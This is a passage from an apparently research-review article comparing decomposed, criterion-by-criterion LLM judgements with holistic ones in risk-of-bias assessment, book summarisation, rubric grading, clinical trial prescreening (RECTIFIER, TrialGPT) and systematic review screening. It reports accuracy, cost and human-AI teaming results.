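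People do all their work in this method while designing the program, and nobody checks the finished program's steps on a new paper. The developers also had the right answers throughout, whereas Ought was originally concerned with tasks for which nobody has them. Reppert and colleagues therefore show that readable steps help developers repair a program, but they did not test whether such steps help people supervise answers they could not otherwise judge.

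### Newer models on a similar task

Ought chose the placebo and adherence questions because reviewers use them to assess risk of bias, the danger that flaws in a trial have distorted its result. The standard assessment tool, from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, is already split into steps. Reviewers answer up to 22 questions, then use flowcharts to turn the answers into ratings for five domains. The overall rating generally matches the worst domain rating.

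Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues (2025) built *ROBoto2*, a system in which an expert can correct each answer before the flowcharts run, adding the stage review that Ought's finished programs lacked. They also tested models on 245 trials that experts had assessed by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.60 when it read one retrieved paragraph per question, 0.67 with five, and 0.71 with the whole paper. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did better with the whole paper than with retrieved paragraphs. Selecting paragraphs, which took up much of Ought's effort, now seems to matter less, at least for documents of this length. Small differences between the scores are hard to interpret because two experts who assessed the same 20 papers reached a kappa of only 0.40.

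Later evidence better supports the fixed aggregation rule. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models produce the answers, the domain ratings and the overall rating, then checked whether each model's ratings followed from its own answers under Cochrane's rules. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a consistent rating for a single domain 88% of the time, but its ratings for all five domains were consistent in only 47% of assessments.

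Huang and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, and multiplying the five domains' rates does give 47%. But most of the loss comes from one domain, departures from the intended treatment, where the model was consistent only 58% of the time, while the product of the other four rates is 81%. Applying Cochrane's rules to the models' answers, instead of asking the models for the ratings, raised accuracy by 2% to 24% and requires no extra model calls.

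### Summarising books that the raters had not read

OpenAI had already applied the idea to much longer texts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks and the model summarised each chunk. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating the process until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries for individual steps and chose the better of two model summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step.

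Wu and colleagues split the task mainly to save human time. Having people read whole books would have taken more than 50 times as long per training example. They also expected shorter tasks to be easier for the model, and the method to work on books of any length. A person could trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage, or write the final summary from the lower-level summaries.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. On average, they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries from any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

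Many of the book summaries read like lists of events. Some mistakes came from passages that were misleading on their own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which had only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A reviewer with only the same passage could easily approve the mistake. Reviewers who check each step can also miss a theme such as growing resentment, if the signs in each chapter are too slight to appear in that chapter's summary.

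Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a whole book at once, so they could not measure what splitting gained or lost. Splitting is still useful even though later models can read many books whole. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), models evaluated books of up to 128,000 tokens in one pass, and their ratings correlated poorly with people's. Evaluating from a summary took less time, and one good summary could be reused for several evaluations. However, merging summaries still introduces errors. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), Llama 3.1 models produced more faithful summaries when the merging step also received relevant passages from the source, which fits Bu and colleagues' results on mathematics problems.

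### Grading by criterion or as a whole

Grading allows a more direct comparison, because people have scored the same work both by criterion and as a whole. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models grade how well responses followed instructions, either by giving an overall score from 1 to 5 or by answering a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The table shows the models' agreement with human graders, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

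| Grading method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| One call per requirement | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All requirements in one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The first row uses people's overall scores and the other two use their yes-or-no answers, so the drop from the first row to the second may not be a real loss. The last two rows are directly comparable. When GPT-4o and Llama answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes".

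Results for student essays were mixed. For one assignment, which had a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o with separate calls agreed with people more on four of the five criteria than on the overall score. For the other two assignments, it agreed more on the overall score than on any criterion.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a larger test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave a verdict on every criterion, whether they judged one criterion per call or read the whole rubric at once. Switching between the two methods changed individual scores but none of the main conclusions about accuracy, cost or shared errors. This weakens the case for paying for separate calls when using current models.

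Separate calls also did not make the models' errors independent. On criteria with graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with people, although noise in the human labels may explain part of this. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that when Jev, the decision model from Ibrahim and Zaki's cost study, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected for independent errors. Clearer criteria may not help either, since in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics brought model judges closer to one another but not to people.

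These studies measure agreement, not whether people catch more errors. *SESSE* (2026) argues that splitting a judgement should make it easier to check, because a person can recheck one answer without redoing the whole. Human checks still seem necessary. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), replacing one human grader with a model lowered agreement within the group on 12 of 103 criteria. Adding up the criterion scores smoothed out many of the differences, but an eligibility rule that requires every criterion to be met would be less tolerant of them.

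The benefit of splitting also depends on what is split. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked models whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, and counted an answer as only partly supported if it left something out. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85% of the time when it judged the answer as a whole, but 78% when it checked each claim in the answer, because that check does not detect omissions. When it checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, it was right 97.5% of the time and used 28% more tokens.

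Zhang had created the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference material, and the last method checks for exactly this kind of omission. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand using a looser standard of completeness, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than judging the answer as a whole.

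## Finding patients for clinical trials

Hospitals have used decomposed pipelines on real patients and counted how many joined a trial, which makes recruitment a harder test of these systems than grading. Recruitment usually starts with prescreening, in which staff check a patient's records against a few key criteria before a full assessment.

### How RECTIFIER screens a patient

RECTIFIER is the heart failure pipeline that Unlu and colleagues built at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. It helps find patients for a trial that compares two ways of managing heart failure drugs remotely. The trial has 23 eligibility criteria, ten of which can be checked using ordinary database fields. For the other 13, someone has to read the notes to find out whether the patient has symptomatic heart failure and whether any of 12 exclusions applies, such as dialysis, pregnancy or hospice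 care.

The pipeline works as follows:

1. A program cuts two years of a patient's notes, 120 on average, into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens.
2. For each of the 13 questions, it finds the three passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. GPT-4 reads one question with its three passages and answers "yes" or "no". It does not see its answers to the other questions.
4. A fixed rule accepts patients who have symptomatic heart failure and none of the exclusions. Staff take over from there.

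A reviewer can trace each passage back to its source note. The developers tuned the prompts on 100 patients and checked the changes on another 282. With shorter passages, the search could find a patient's valve disease but miss the operation that replaced the valve, or miss that a patient had stopped taking a drug.

### The test on 1,894 patients

Unlu and colleagues then ran the pipeline on 1,894 patients whom staff had already screened. One clinician, who did not see the earlier answers, supplied the reference standard. Many answers were missing because staff stop reading a chart once they find a reason to exclude the patient, so only 1,509 patients had enough answers to judge their eligibility overall. Of these, 1,162 were eligible.

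The researchers also tried a cheaper version with two prompts, one for heart failure and one for all 12 exclusions. The patient counts below are approximate, calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible patients rejected | Ineligible patients accepted | Model cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 separate questions | 92.3% | 93.9% | 89 | 21 | 10 cents |
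| Two combined prompts | 73.7% | 77.9% | 306 | 77 | 2 cents |
| Study staff | 90.1% | 83.6% | 115 | 57 | – |

RECTIFIER's lead over the staff comes almost entirely from one question, whether the patient has symptomatic heart failure. The tool answered it correctly for 97.9% of patients and the staff for 91.7%. On the other 12 questions, their accuracy never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points. The heart failure question takes the most judgement because the staff must decide whether a patient's symptoms come from the heart, and they have no clinical licence.

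The pipeline was at least 97.9% accurate on every question but still rejected 7.7% of eligible patients, because a single wrong answer is enough to reject someone (the section on errors and costs gives the formula).

The version published in the journal *NEJM AI* matches on these points. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* gives the same accuracy ranges for single questions but gives the cost as 11 cents instead of 10.

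When GPT-4 screened patients using combined prompts, at 2 cents each, its verdicts were right for about 75% of them. Accepting everyone would have been right for 77%. Some accounts quote the lower price without this accuracy. For example, *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) credits retrieval and other measures with cutting the cost of screening a patient with GPT-4 from $15.88 to 2 cents.

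### Separate questions or separate searches?

The gap between the first two rows of the table may not be due to splitting alone, because the two versions probably read different text. The standard version uses each question as a search query, so the 12 exclusion questions retrieve up to 36 passages in total. If the combined prompt went through the same search, it retrieved only three passages for all 12 conditions. The costs fit this explanation, because GPT-4's price depends on the amount of text and the combined version cost a fifth as much.

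Incomplete evidence could cause both kinds of extra error. If no retrieved passage mentions dialysis, the model is likely to answer "no" and accept a patient it should exclude. If a passage mentions severe valve disease but the search misses the later operation, the model rejects a patient it should accept. The developers saw this second mistake with short passages. The heart failure question had its own prompt in both versions, so the extra errors presumably came from the exclusion criteria.

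A cleaner test would give the combined prompt every passage that the separate searches found, but Unlu and colleagues report no such test. Wornow and colleagues kept the notes the same in their trial-matching study, and asking separate questions improved the results only slightly. This suggests that RECTIFIER gained more from searching separately than from asking separately.

Splitting the questions into separate prompts also costs much less in RECTIFIER than it did for Wornow and colleagues, because each prompt includes only the passages for its question instead of all the notes. Combining the questions and their passages into one prompt would save little, since the model would still have to process all the passages.

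Because the model receives only the retrieved passages, its accuracy depends on the search. Morrison and colleagues warn that searching by similarity can lose the order of events, which matters when a criterion asks about a patient's current treatment. Unlu and colleagues suggest ranking passages by date for such questions. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 might have been more accurate with the full chart, but at a much higher cost.

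### Recruiting with RECTIFIER

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2025 used RECTIFIER to recruit for the heart failure trial itself. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that the researchers assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to screening with RECTIFIER. In the RECTIFIER group, staff briefly reviewed the charts the tool had passed. Callers who did not know how a patient had been screened then invited the eligible patients to take part.

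| | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 | 284 |
| Patients enrolled | 35 | 19 |

*AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, in Journal for Clinical Studies, reports eligibility rates of 20.4% and 12.7%. Enrolment almost doubled, but only 54 people enrolled in total. With groups of about equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of enrolment between the two groups is roughly 1.05 to 3.2.

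Both groups had a set period to screen charts, so the result reflects speed as well as accuracy, and speed probably explains most of it. In the earlier test, RECTIFIER found 92.3% of eligible patients and the staff found 90.1%, a difference far too small to produce 61% more eligible patients. The staff in the manual group more likely ran out of time. The faster screening is still useful to a hospital that wants to fill a trial quickly.

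Staff in the RECTIFIER group never saw the patients the tool had rejected, so they could not catch anyone it had missed. RECTIFIER found 458 eligible patients. If it again missed 7.7% of those eligible, it missed about 38 more, or roughly one in every 50 charts it rejected. Staff could check this estimate by reading a random sample of a few hundred rejected charts.

The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among the people who enrolled, but with 54 people, only a very large difference would have been significant. Three of the researchers hold equity in AIwithCare.

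The trial shows that this workflow recruits faster than manual screening, but no group used an end-to-end model, so the result does not show that splitting the judgement is the reason.

### Cancer records, read with and without AI

RECTIFIER saved time because staff didn't have to read most of the charts. In *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency*, Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues (2026) tested having staff still read every chart, but with help from AI. They compared this with staff alone and AI alone.

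The AI looked for 13 common eligibility criteria, according to *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim report on the same trial. Massive Bio, a trial-matching company, describes more of the design in *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, its account of results presented in 2025. Two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, working either alone or with an AI that highlighted relevant information, as decided at random. Their accuracy was 76.1% with the AI and 71.5% without it, so they made about a sixth fewer errors with its help.

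Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the coordinators alone. The coordinators and the AI together therefore did better than either alone. This is more encouraging than a result in which people only approach the accuracy of a more accurate AI, because here the human contribution was necessary.

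The improvement was greatest on criteria about tumour biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Winship Cancer Institute says manual review is especially prone to error on biomarkers and staging. But Parikh and colleagues also found that automation bias limited performance in some areas. OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh* quotes him calling for randomised evidence on where AI "can quietly make things worse".

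Even when AI help improves people's average performance, they may do better without it on some criteria. With a decomposed pipeline, a hospital can show the AI's answers only for criteria where testing has found that they help, which an end-to-end verdict doesn't allow.

The AI saved almost no time, with reviews averaging 37.4 minutes in one condition and 37.8 in the other. This is unsurprising if coordinators still have to read the chart to check the AI's findings. The two trials suggest that most of the time a hospital saves comes from leaving charts unread, which also causes it to miss patients the tool wrongly rejects.

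Parikh estimates that the gain in accuracy could mean 10 to 20 more patients screened each week at a busy cancer centre. The trial used old records, so none of its patients received an offer as a result. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

### From eligible to enrolled

Finding more eligible patients does not always fill a trial. In the *JAMA* study, about 7% of eligible patients enrolled in each group, so enrolment rose roughly in line with the number found. In *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials*, however, Liu, Gong and colleagues combined broad AI prescreening with expert checks. They identified patients better, but consent and enrolment did not rise in proportion. Schrag (2025) found that using AI to interpret imaging reports did not increase enrolment in cancer treatment trials.

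The AI in Schrag's study was meant to predict which patients were about to change treatment, and so might be open to a trial, whereas RECTIFIER checked eligibility. Better eligibility checks make no difference if doctors do not raise the trial with a patient or the patient lives too far away.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, has planned a trial that measures enrolment directly. It will use MSK-MATCH, a prescreening system that Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues introduced in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (2025). A research coordinator verifies the system's findings before the patient's doctor receives a summary report. The trial aims to cover 2,500 first visits to the centre's breast radiation service. The service will use the system in alternate months, and researchers will count the patients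 who join a treatment trial within 60 days.

Because the months alternate, the same doctors work under both conditions. However, a doctor who learns about an open trial from one month's reports may remember it the next month, which would make the system look less useful than it is.

### TrialGPT and the problem of adding up criteria

RECTIFIER screens many patients for one trial, while TrialGPT, developed at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), searches thousands of trials for one patient. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT's three steps.

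GPT-4 first writes up to 32 keywords about the patient, and a search engine uses them to shortlist trials. A shortlist of just 5.5% of the collection keeps 90% of the relevant trials. GPT-4 then assesses the patient against each criterion of each shortlisted trial. It writes an explanation, lists the sentences in the patient's notes that support it, and chooses a label such as "included", "not included" or "not enough information". The system combines the labels into a score for each trial.

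The middle step separates the criteria less than it appears to, because GPT-4 handles all of a trial's inclusion criteria in one call and all its exclusion criteria in another.

Three doctors checked 1,015 of the answers. GPT-4 was right 87.3% of the time and the individual doctors 88.7% to 90.0% of the time, measured against the labels the doctors eventually agreed on. The doctors judged 87.8% of GPT-4's explanations correct and 2.6% plainly incorrect. Many of the wrong labels would not have changed a verdict. GPT-4 recognised all the exclusion criteria that did apply, and mostly confused labels such as "not excluded" and "not applicable", neither of which rules a patient out.

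Jin and colleagues also compared ways of combining the answers. Their simplest rule scored a trial by the share of inclusion criteria that the patient met. This rule averaged 0.617 across three measures of how well the system ranked suitable trials and screened out unsuitable ones. An eligibility score that GPT-4 produced from the criterion answers averaged 0.729. Combining all the scores raised the average only to 0.731.

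Huang and colleagues found the opposite for risk of bias, where fixed rules did better than asking the models for a rating. The results probably differ because Cochrane publishes official rules that define the right answer for risk of bias, and no one has published an equivalent for trial eligibility. The share of criteria met is a poor substitute, because a patient who fails one essential criterion out of 20 still scores 95%.

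Morrison and colleagues report that requiring patients to meet every criterion, by contrast, often excludes people who could join in practice. They cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which giving more weight to the important criteria produced better matches. Setting these weights takes knowledge of the field, and trial staff could improve a pipeline by setting them before it processes any charts. Using GPT-4's score avoids this work, but then a reviewer can't see exactly how the answers led to the verdict.

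Two doctors also tried TrialGPT on six invented patients, modelled on real referrals, and six cancer trials. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor worked with TrialGPT's answers and the other without. The answers cut screening time by 42.6%. Accuracy was 97.2% with them and 91.7% without, a difference of two pairs.

Other hospitals have since adapted TrialGPT. One version is Syed and colleagues' screening tool, whose results on 149 patients illustrate the accuracy measures in the first section.

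### TrialGPT 2.0 uses one call per trial

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, which largely abandons the previous version's criterion-by-criterion design. The model assesses each trial in a single call and returns reasons for and against eligibility, missing information, a fit score from 0 to 100 and an estimate of its confidence. A clinician can read the reasons, but correcting one does not change the score. Apart from an optional search step for lists of more than 1,500 trials, the system is an end-to-end model with a structured explanation.

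Fang and colleagues compared the two versions on about 75,000 pairs of patients and trials, using GPT-4.1 for both. Averaged across three benchmarks, version 2.0 did better on all four ranking measures, with relative gains of 4.5% to 10.2%. It also ran 3.2 times as fast and used 58% fewer input tokens and 73% fewer output tokens.

This study is one of the few in this field to compare designs using the same model and the same cases. Its results favour the design that uses less computation, so extra computation cannot explain the advantage. This seriously challenges the idea that models need separate questions to judge eligibility well.

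But the new version also added an instruction to weigh a trial's clinical relevance as well as formal eligibility, which may improve rankings regardless of the number of calls. The patient descriptions in these benchmarks were short, averaging about 90 to 160 words, whereas RECTIFIER's patients had 120 notes each. If Anchan and Sen are right that splitting helps when the text becomes a burden, it should help little with a paragraph and perhaps more with a full medical record.

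A second benchmark contains 126 invented patients, each written by NIH investigators to suit a particular trial. TrialGPT 2.0 ranked that trial in its top ten for 70% of patients, compared with 54% for the first version. ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking did so for 43%, but it had to search the NIH website for trials itself, so its score reflects the search as well as the judgement.

### What TrialGPT 2.0 adds to clinicians' work

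Fang and colleagues tested how TrialGPT 2.0 affected reviewers, using 100 cancer patients and nine trials at the National Cancer Institute. Two clinicians each judged all 900 patient-trial pairs. Each had the system's assessments for a different half of the patients, so every pair received one assisted and one unassisted judgement.

Assistance cut the average time per patient from 129.8 seconds to 58.4, a 55.0% reduction. Those figures leave out the time spent reading about the patient. The referral notes averaged 325 words, which take perhaps 80 seconds to read, and adding that to both averages reduces the saving to about a third. The saving would be smaller still if the clinicians had to find the facts in a full medical record, which may be why Parikh and colleagues saw no saving.

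Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the kinds of error did. The table shows the number of pairs for which a judgement was the opposite of the reference standard, either strongly recommending an unsuitable trial or dismissing a suitable one.

| | Agreement with reference | Unsuitable trial strongly recommended | Suitable trial dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |
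| Clinicians alone | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |

Assistance almost eliminated the first kind of error. It did not reduce the second kind, though the counts are too small to show that it increased it. A later check will usually catch a patient who should not be in a trial, but a suitable trial that everyone has dismissed is unlikely to be reconsidered.

The comparison between clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 gives the clinicians an advantage unrelated to skill. The reference standard came from three sets of labels, with a fourth clinician settling disagreements, and two of those sets were the same clinician judgements being scored.

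The system has also worked alongside a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who discuss treatment for individual patients, at the University of Illinois. From February to July 2026, staff and TrialGPT 2.0 each drew up a list of possible trials for 27 patients. The board reviewed the lists together and recommended 54 trials:

- 37 came only from TrialGPT 2.0.
- 9 came only from the staff.
- 8 were on both lists.

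The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. One advantage over the arrangement in the RECTIFIER trial is that staff searched independently, so the board could see what the system had missed as well as what it had added. Running both searches saves no staff time, however, so a hospital might do so for an initial period and then continue the staff search for only a sample of patients.

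The results do not show how much of the gain depended on AI, because a second staff member searching the same list of 1,871 trials might also have found suitable ones. Fang and colleagues also did not follow the patients to see whether they enrolled.

The board had to review 339 trials proposed by TrialGPT 2.0 to find those 45 useful suggestions. The clinicians considered the patient ineligible for only 12 of the trials. They set aside another 282 for which the patient seemed eligible, often because standard treatment was a better option, the evidence for the drug was weak or the patient was too frail for intensive therapy. Even a pipeline that answered every eligibility question correctly would have left most of this selection to the board.

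In three cases, all the recommended trials came from the staff's list because TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the criteria too literally. One patient had received chemotherapy, so the system ruled out a trial for previously untreated people. The clinicians knew that doctors had mistaken the patient's lung tumour for the spread of another cancer and had chosen the chemotherapy to treat that other cancer. They kept the trial on the list because the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.

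## Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question and combines the results. Reviewers choose papers by applying written criteria, much as hospital staff do when they screen patients for a trial. RECTIFIER did far better with separate questions than with combined ones, probably because each question had its own search. Reviewers start with only a title and an abstract, which leaves nothing to search, so this task shows the effect of separate questions more directly.

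### How people screen papers

Before the search, the review team writes inclusion criteria, such as "the paper is a primary study", and exclusion criteria, such as "the paper is not in English". Under the usual rule, the team rejects a paper that fails any inclusion criterion or meets any exclusion criterion. Two people read every title and abstract independently, and a third settles their disagreements. They then repeat the process with the full texts of the remaining papers.

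Screening studies for a systematic review takes a long time. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite estimates of 67 weeks to complete a review and 89 seconds to screen one paper. At that speed, two people who each screen the same 5,000 abstracts need almost 250 hours in total.

Missing a relevant paper is worse than keeping an irrelevant one. Someone has to spend time reading the full text of an irrelevant paper, but will usually reject it at that point. Nobody looks again at a relevant paper that both screeners rejected, so its results never enter the analysis.

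In the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 people made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single readers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. If one vote were enough to keep a paper and the two readers' misses were independent, pairs would miss just under 2%. A second reader therefore helps mostly because people tend to miss different papers.

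The published decisions that researchers use to score AI tools contain errors too. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* puts the total rate of wrong inclusions and exclusions at 10.76%, and suggests that an automated tool with a similar error rate may be good enough.

### The model's verdict or a computed one

In *A Novel Question-Answering Framework for Automated Citation Screening Using Large Language Models*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2023) had already proposed one way to turn screening into a set of questions. Huotala and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether the model should give the overall verdict itself or a fixed rule should compute it from the model's answers to the criteria.

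The study used SESR-Eval, a benchmark of 34,528 papers that review teams had already screened for 24 software engineering reviews. To limit costs, it tested eight models on a 5% sample of 1,726 papers, about 360 of them relevant. In one condition, each model judged a paper against every criterion and gave an overall verdict. In the other, the model judged only the criteria, and a program applied the review's own rule, for example that a paper must meet all three inclusion criteria and neither exclusion criterion.

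| Model | MCC, model's verdict | MCC, computed verdict | Relevant papers missed, model's verdict | Relevant papers missed, computed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 221 | 235 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.39 | 217 | 222 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.42 | 0.39 | 200 | 210 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 239 | 248 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 209 | 205 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.41 | 0.40 | 185 | 197 |
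| GPT-5.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 213 | 232 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.38 | 0.33 | 214 | 227 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.39 | 212 | 222 |

Average recall fell from 0.41 to 0.38 and precision from 0.64 to 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the change in average MCC runs from −0.04 to −0.01, so the loss is probably real but small. Huotala and colleagues call the loss slight but advise against computing the verdict because it leads to more missed papers, the more serious kind of error. Judging from their figures, the rule rejected about ten more relevant papers per model and let in about 85 irrelevant ones, as many as before.

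A team that wants to trace and correct each verdict might accept an MCC that is 0.02 lower. Both methods also missed about 60% of the relevant papers, which is a larger problem and would be unacceptable in any review.

In both conditions the model answered all the criteria in a single response, so this experiment tests the aggregation rule and not the effect of separate calls. For the computed verdict, Huotala and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt on interpreting the criteria and checked the format of the answers more strictly, so the rule may not be responsible for the whole difference. They plan to test a version in which several small models each judge different criteria.

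### How one wrong answer excludes a paper

The 24 reviews have 203 criteria, an average of about 8.5 each. A relevant paper has to pass all of its review's criteria, so errors compound as they do in trial screening. With eight criteria and independent errors, a model that judged each criterion correctly 89% of the time would keep just under 40% of the relevant papers, about the same share as the computed verdicts kept.

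This calculation makes the rule look worse than it is, because the models' own verdicts missed almost as many papers. The models seem to apply the criteria strictly whether or not a program combines their answers. Their own verdicts did slightly better, perhaps because a model can give less weight to a criterion when the answer is uncertain, while the rule rejects a paper for a single "no".

Some criteria were also impossible to judge from the abstract. Several reviews had criteria about the year or journal of publication, which an abstract rarely gives. Under a strict rule, a wrong guess on such a criterion is enough to exclude a relevant paper. A pipeline could avoid this by taking the year from the database record and asking the model only about the content.

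A more lenient rule could also reject a paper only when the model is confident that the paper fails a criterion. Huotala and colleagues had the models give both yes-or-no answers and probability estimates, and they plan to study thresholds that maximise recall. With a fixed rule, a review team can change the threshold without running the model again.

Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, reports the opposite pattern. Its criteria-based screening had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.21, while screening by the estimated probability that a paper would advance had a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.46. The two measures add up to 1.20 for the first method and 1.17 for the second, so the methods were about equally good at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones and differed mainly in how readily they kept a paper. Criteria-based screening can therefore be strict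 or lenient, depending on how its rule treats doubtful answers.

### Rewriting the criteria

Huotala and colleagues next tried to improve the criteria for seven reviews on which the models had disagreed or performed badly. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, replaced negative wording with positive, added definitions from the reviews, and deleted criteria that nobody could judge from an abstract. The eight models then rescreened the 448 papers sampled from these reviews, 107 of which were relevant.

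On average, the models missed 89 relevant papers instead of 95. Recall rose from 0.12 to 0.17, but the average MCC fell from 0.12 to 0.11. Almost half of the improvement came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which missed 74 papers instead of 95. Wornow and colleagues gained much more from rewriting the n2c2 definitions for patient screening, possibly because they added rules for specific cases after looking at sample patients, whereas Huotala and colleagues kept as close as possible to the original wording.

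The effect on agreement between the models was larger but uneven. Huotala and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but is more stable when one answer is rare. In one review, a single criterion excluded articles that described prototypes without discussing method, were not in English, had no peer review or duplicated other papers. Agreement on this criterion was 0.475. After the criterion was split, agreement was 1.000 on whether the article was in English but only 0.416 on the part about prototypes.

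After the split, the models disagreed about the difficult part as much as before, so Huotala and colleagues seem to go too far in seeing the result as clear evidence that compound criteria should be split. Splitting does make human review easier, though, because a person can skip the answers about language and check only those about prototypes.

Similar rewordings of screening criteria can have opposite effects on agreement. In a review of minimum viable products (simple early versions of a product), turning one negative inclusion criterion into an exclusion criterion raised agreement from 0.138 to 0.750, but a similar change to another criterion lowered it from 0.741 to 0.130.

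### otto-SR and its reference standard

Results from medicine look far better. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces otto-SR, a workflow that screens articles, extracts data and assesses risk of bias. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, it compares with graduate-level researchers as follows:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
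| Human researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |

A May 2026 conference abstract by Cao, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that the human figures are for pairs of readers. Otto-SR and the human pairs have almost the same specificity, so otto-SR did not achieve its higher sensitivity simply by keeping more papers.

The reference standard was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts. This is a better standard than their decisions on abstracts, because it leaves out papers they kept only to be safe. But it has several weaknesses:

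- An eligible study that the original reviewers overlooked counts as irrelevant, so a screener who finds it loses specificity.
- The researchers in the comparison had not written the reviews, and may not have known how the original authors interpreted unclear criteria. otto-SR had the same handicap, unless its underlying models had seen the published reviews, with their lists of included studies, in training.
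- The human result is low. Pairs in the crowd trial missed only 3% of relevant abstracts, and next to them otto-SR would be about level, not 15 points ahead. The two studies used different reviews, however, and readers who judge full texts as well as abstracts have a second chance to lose a study.

A later phase of the otto-SR study suggests how incomplete the original lists can be. The researchers used the system to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations, and two people checked every discrepancy. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may be newer than those reviews. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review.

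The new analyses produced a statistically significant result in two reviews that had none, and removed one from a third review. This is good evidence that the choice of studies can change a review's conclusions. Cao describes the performance as "superhuman", but the paper's fuller abstract is more cautious, and according to it two people verified the system's output for these analyses. The work shows what such a workflow can do with human checks at the end, but it does not compare a judgement split into parts with a single overall judgement.

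Much of the gap between otto-SR and the models in SESR-Eval probably comes from differences between the reviews. Within SESR-Eval, the share of relevant papers that the models missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. The choice of model mattered much less. On the 5% sample, the eight newer models had an average MCC of 0.365 per review, compared with 0.347 for seven models from about 18 months earlier. When all the papers were pooled, the newer models did slightly worse (0.412 vs. 0.433).

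Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress on this task has largely stalled. The evidence for that is limited because six of the eight newer models ran at low reasoning effort, none received worked examples, and some of the developers have since released stronger models. The results do show that a tool's high score on five medical reviews is weak evidence of how it will perform on a review with vaguer criteria.

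### A person and a model reading in parallel

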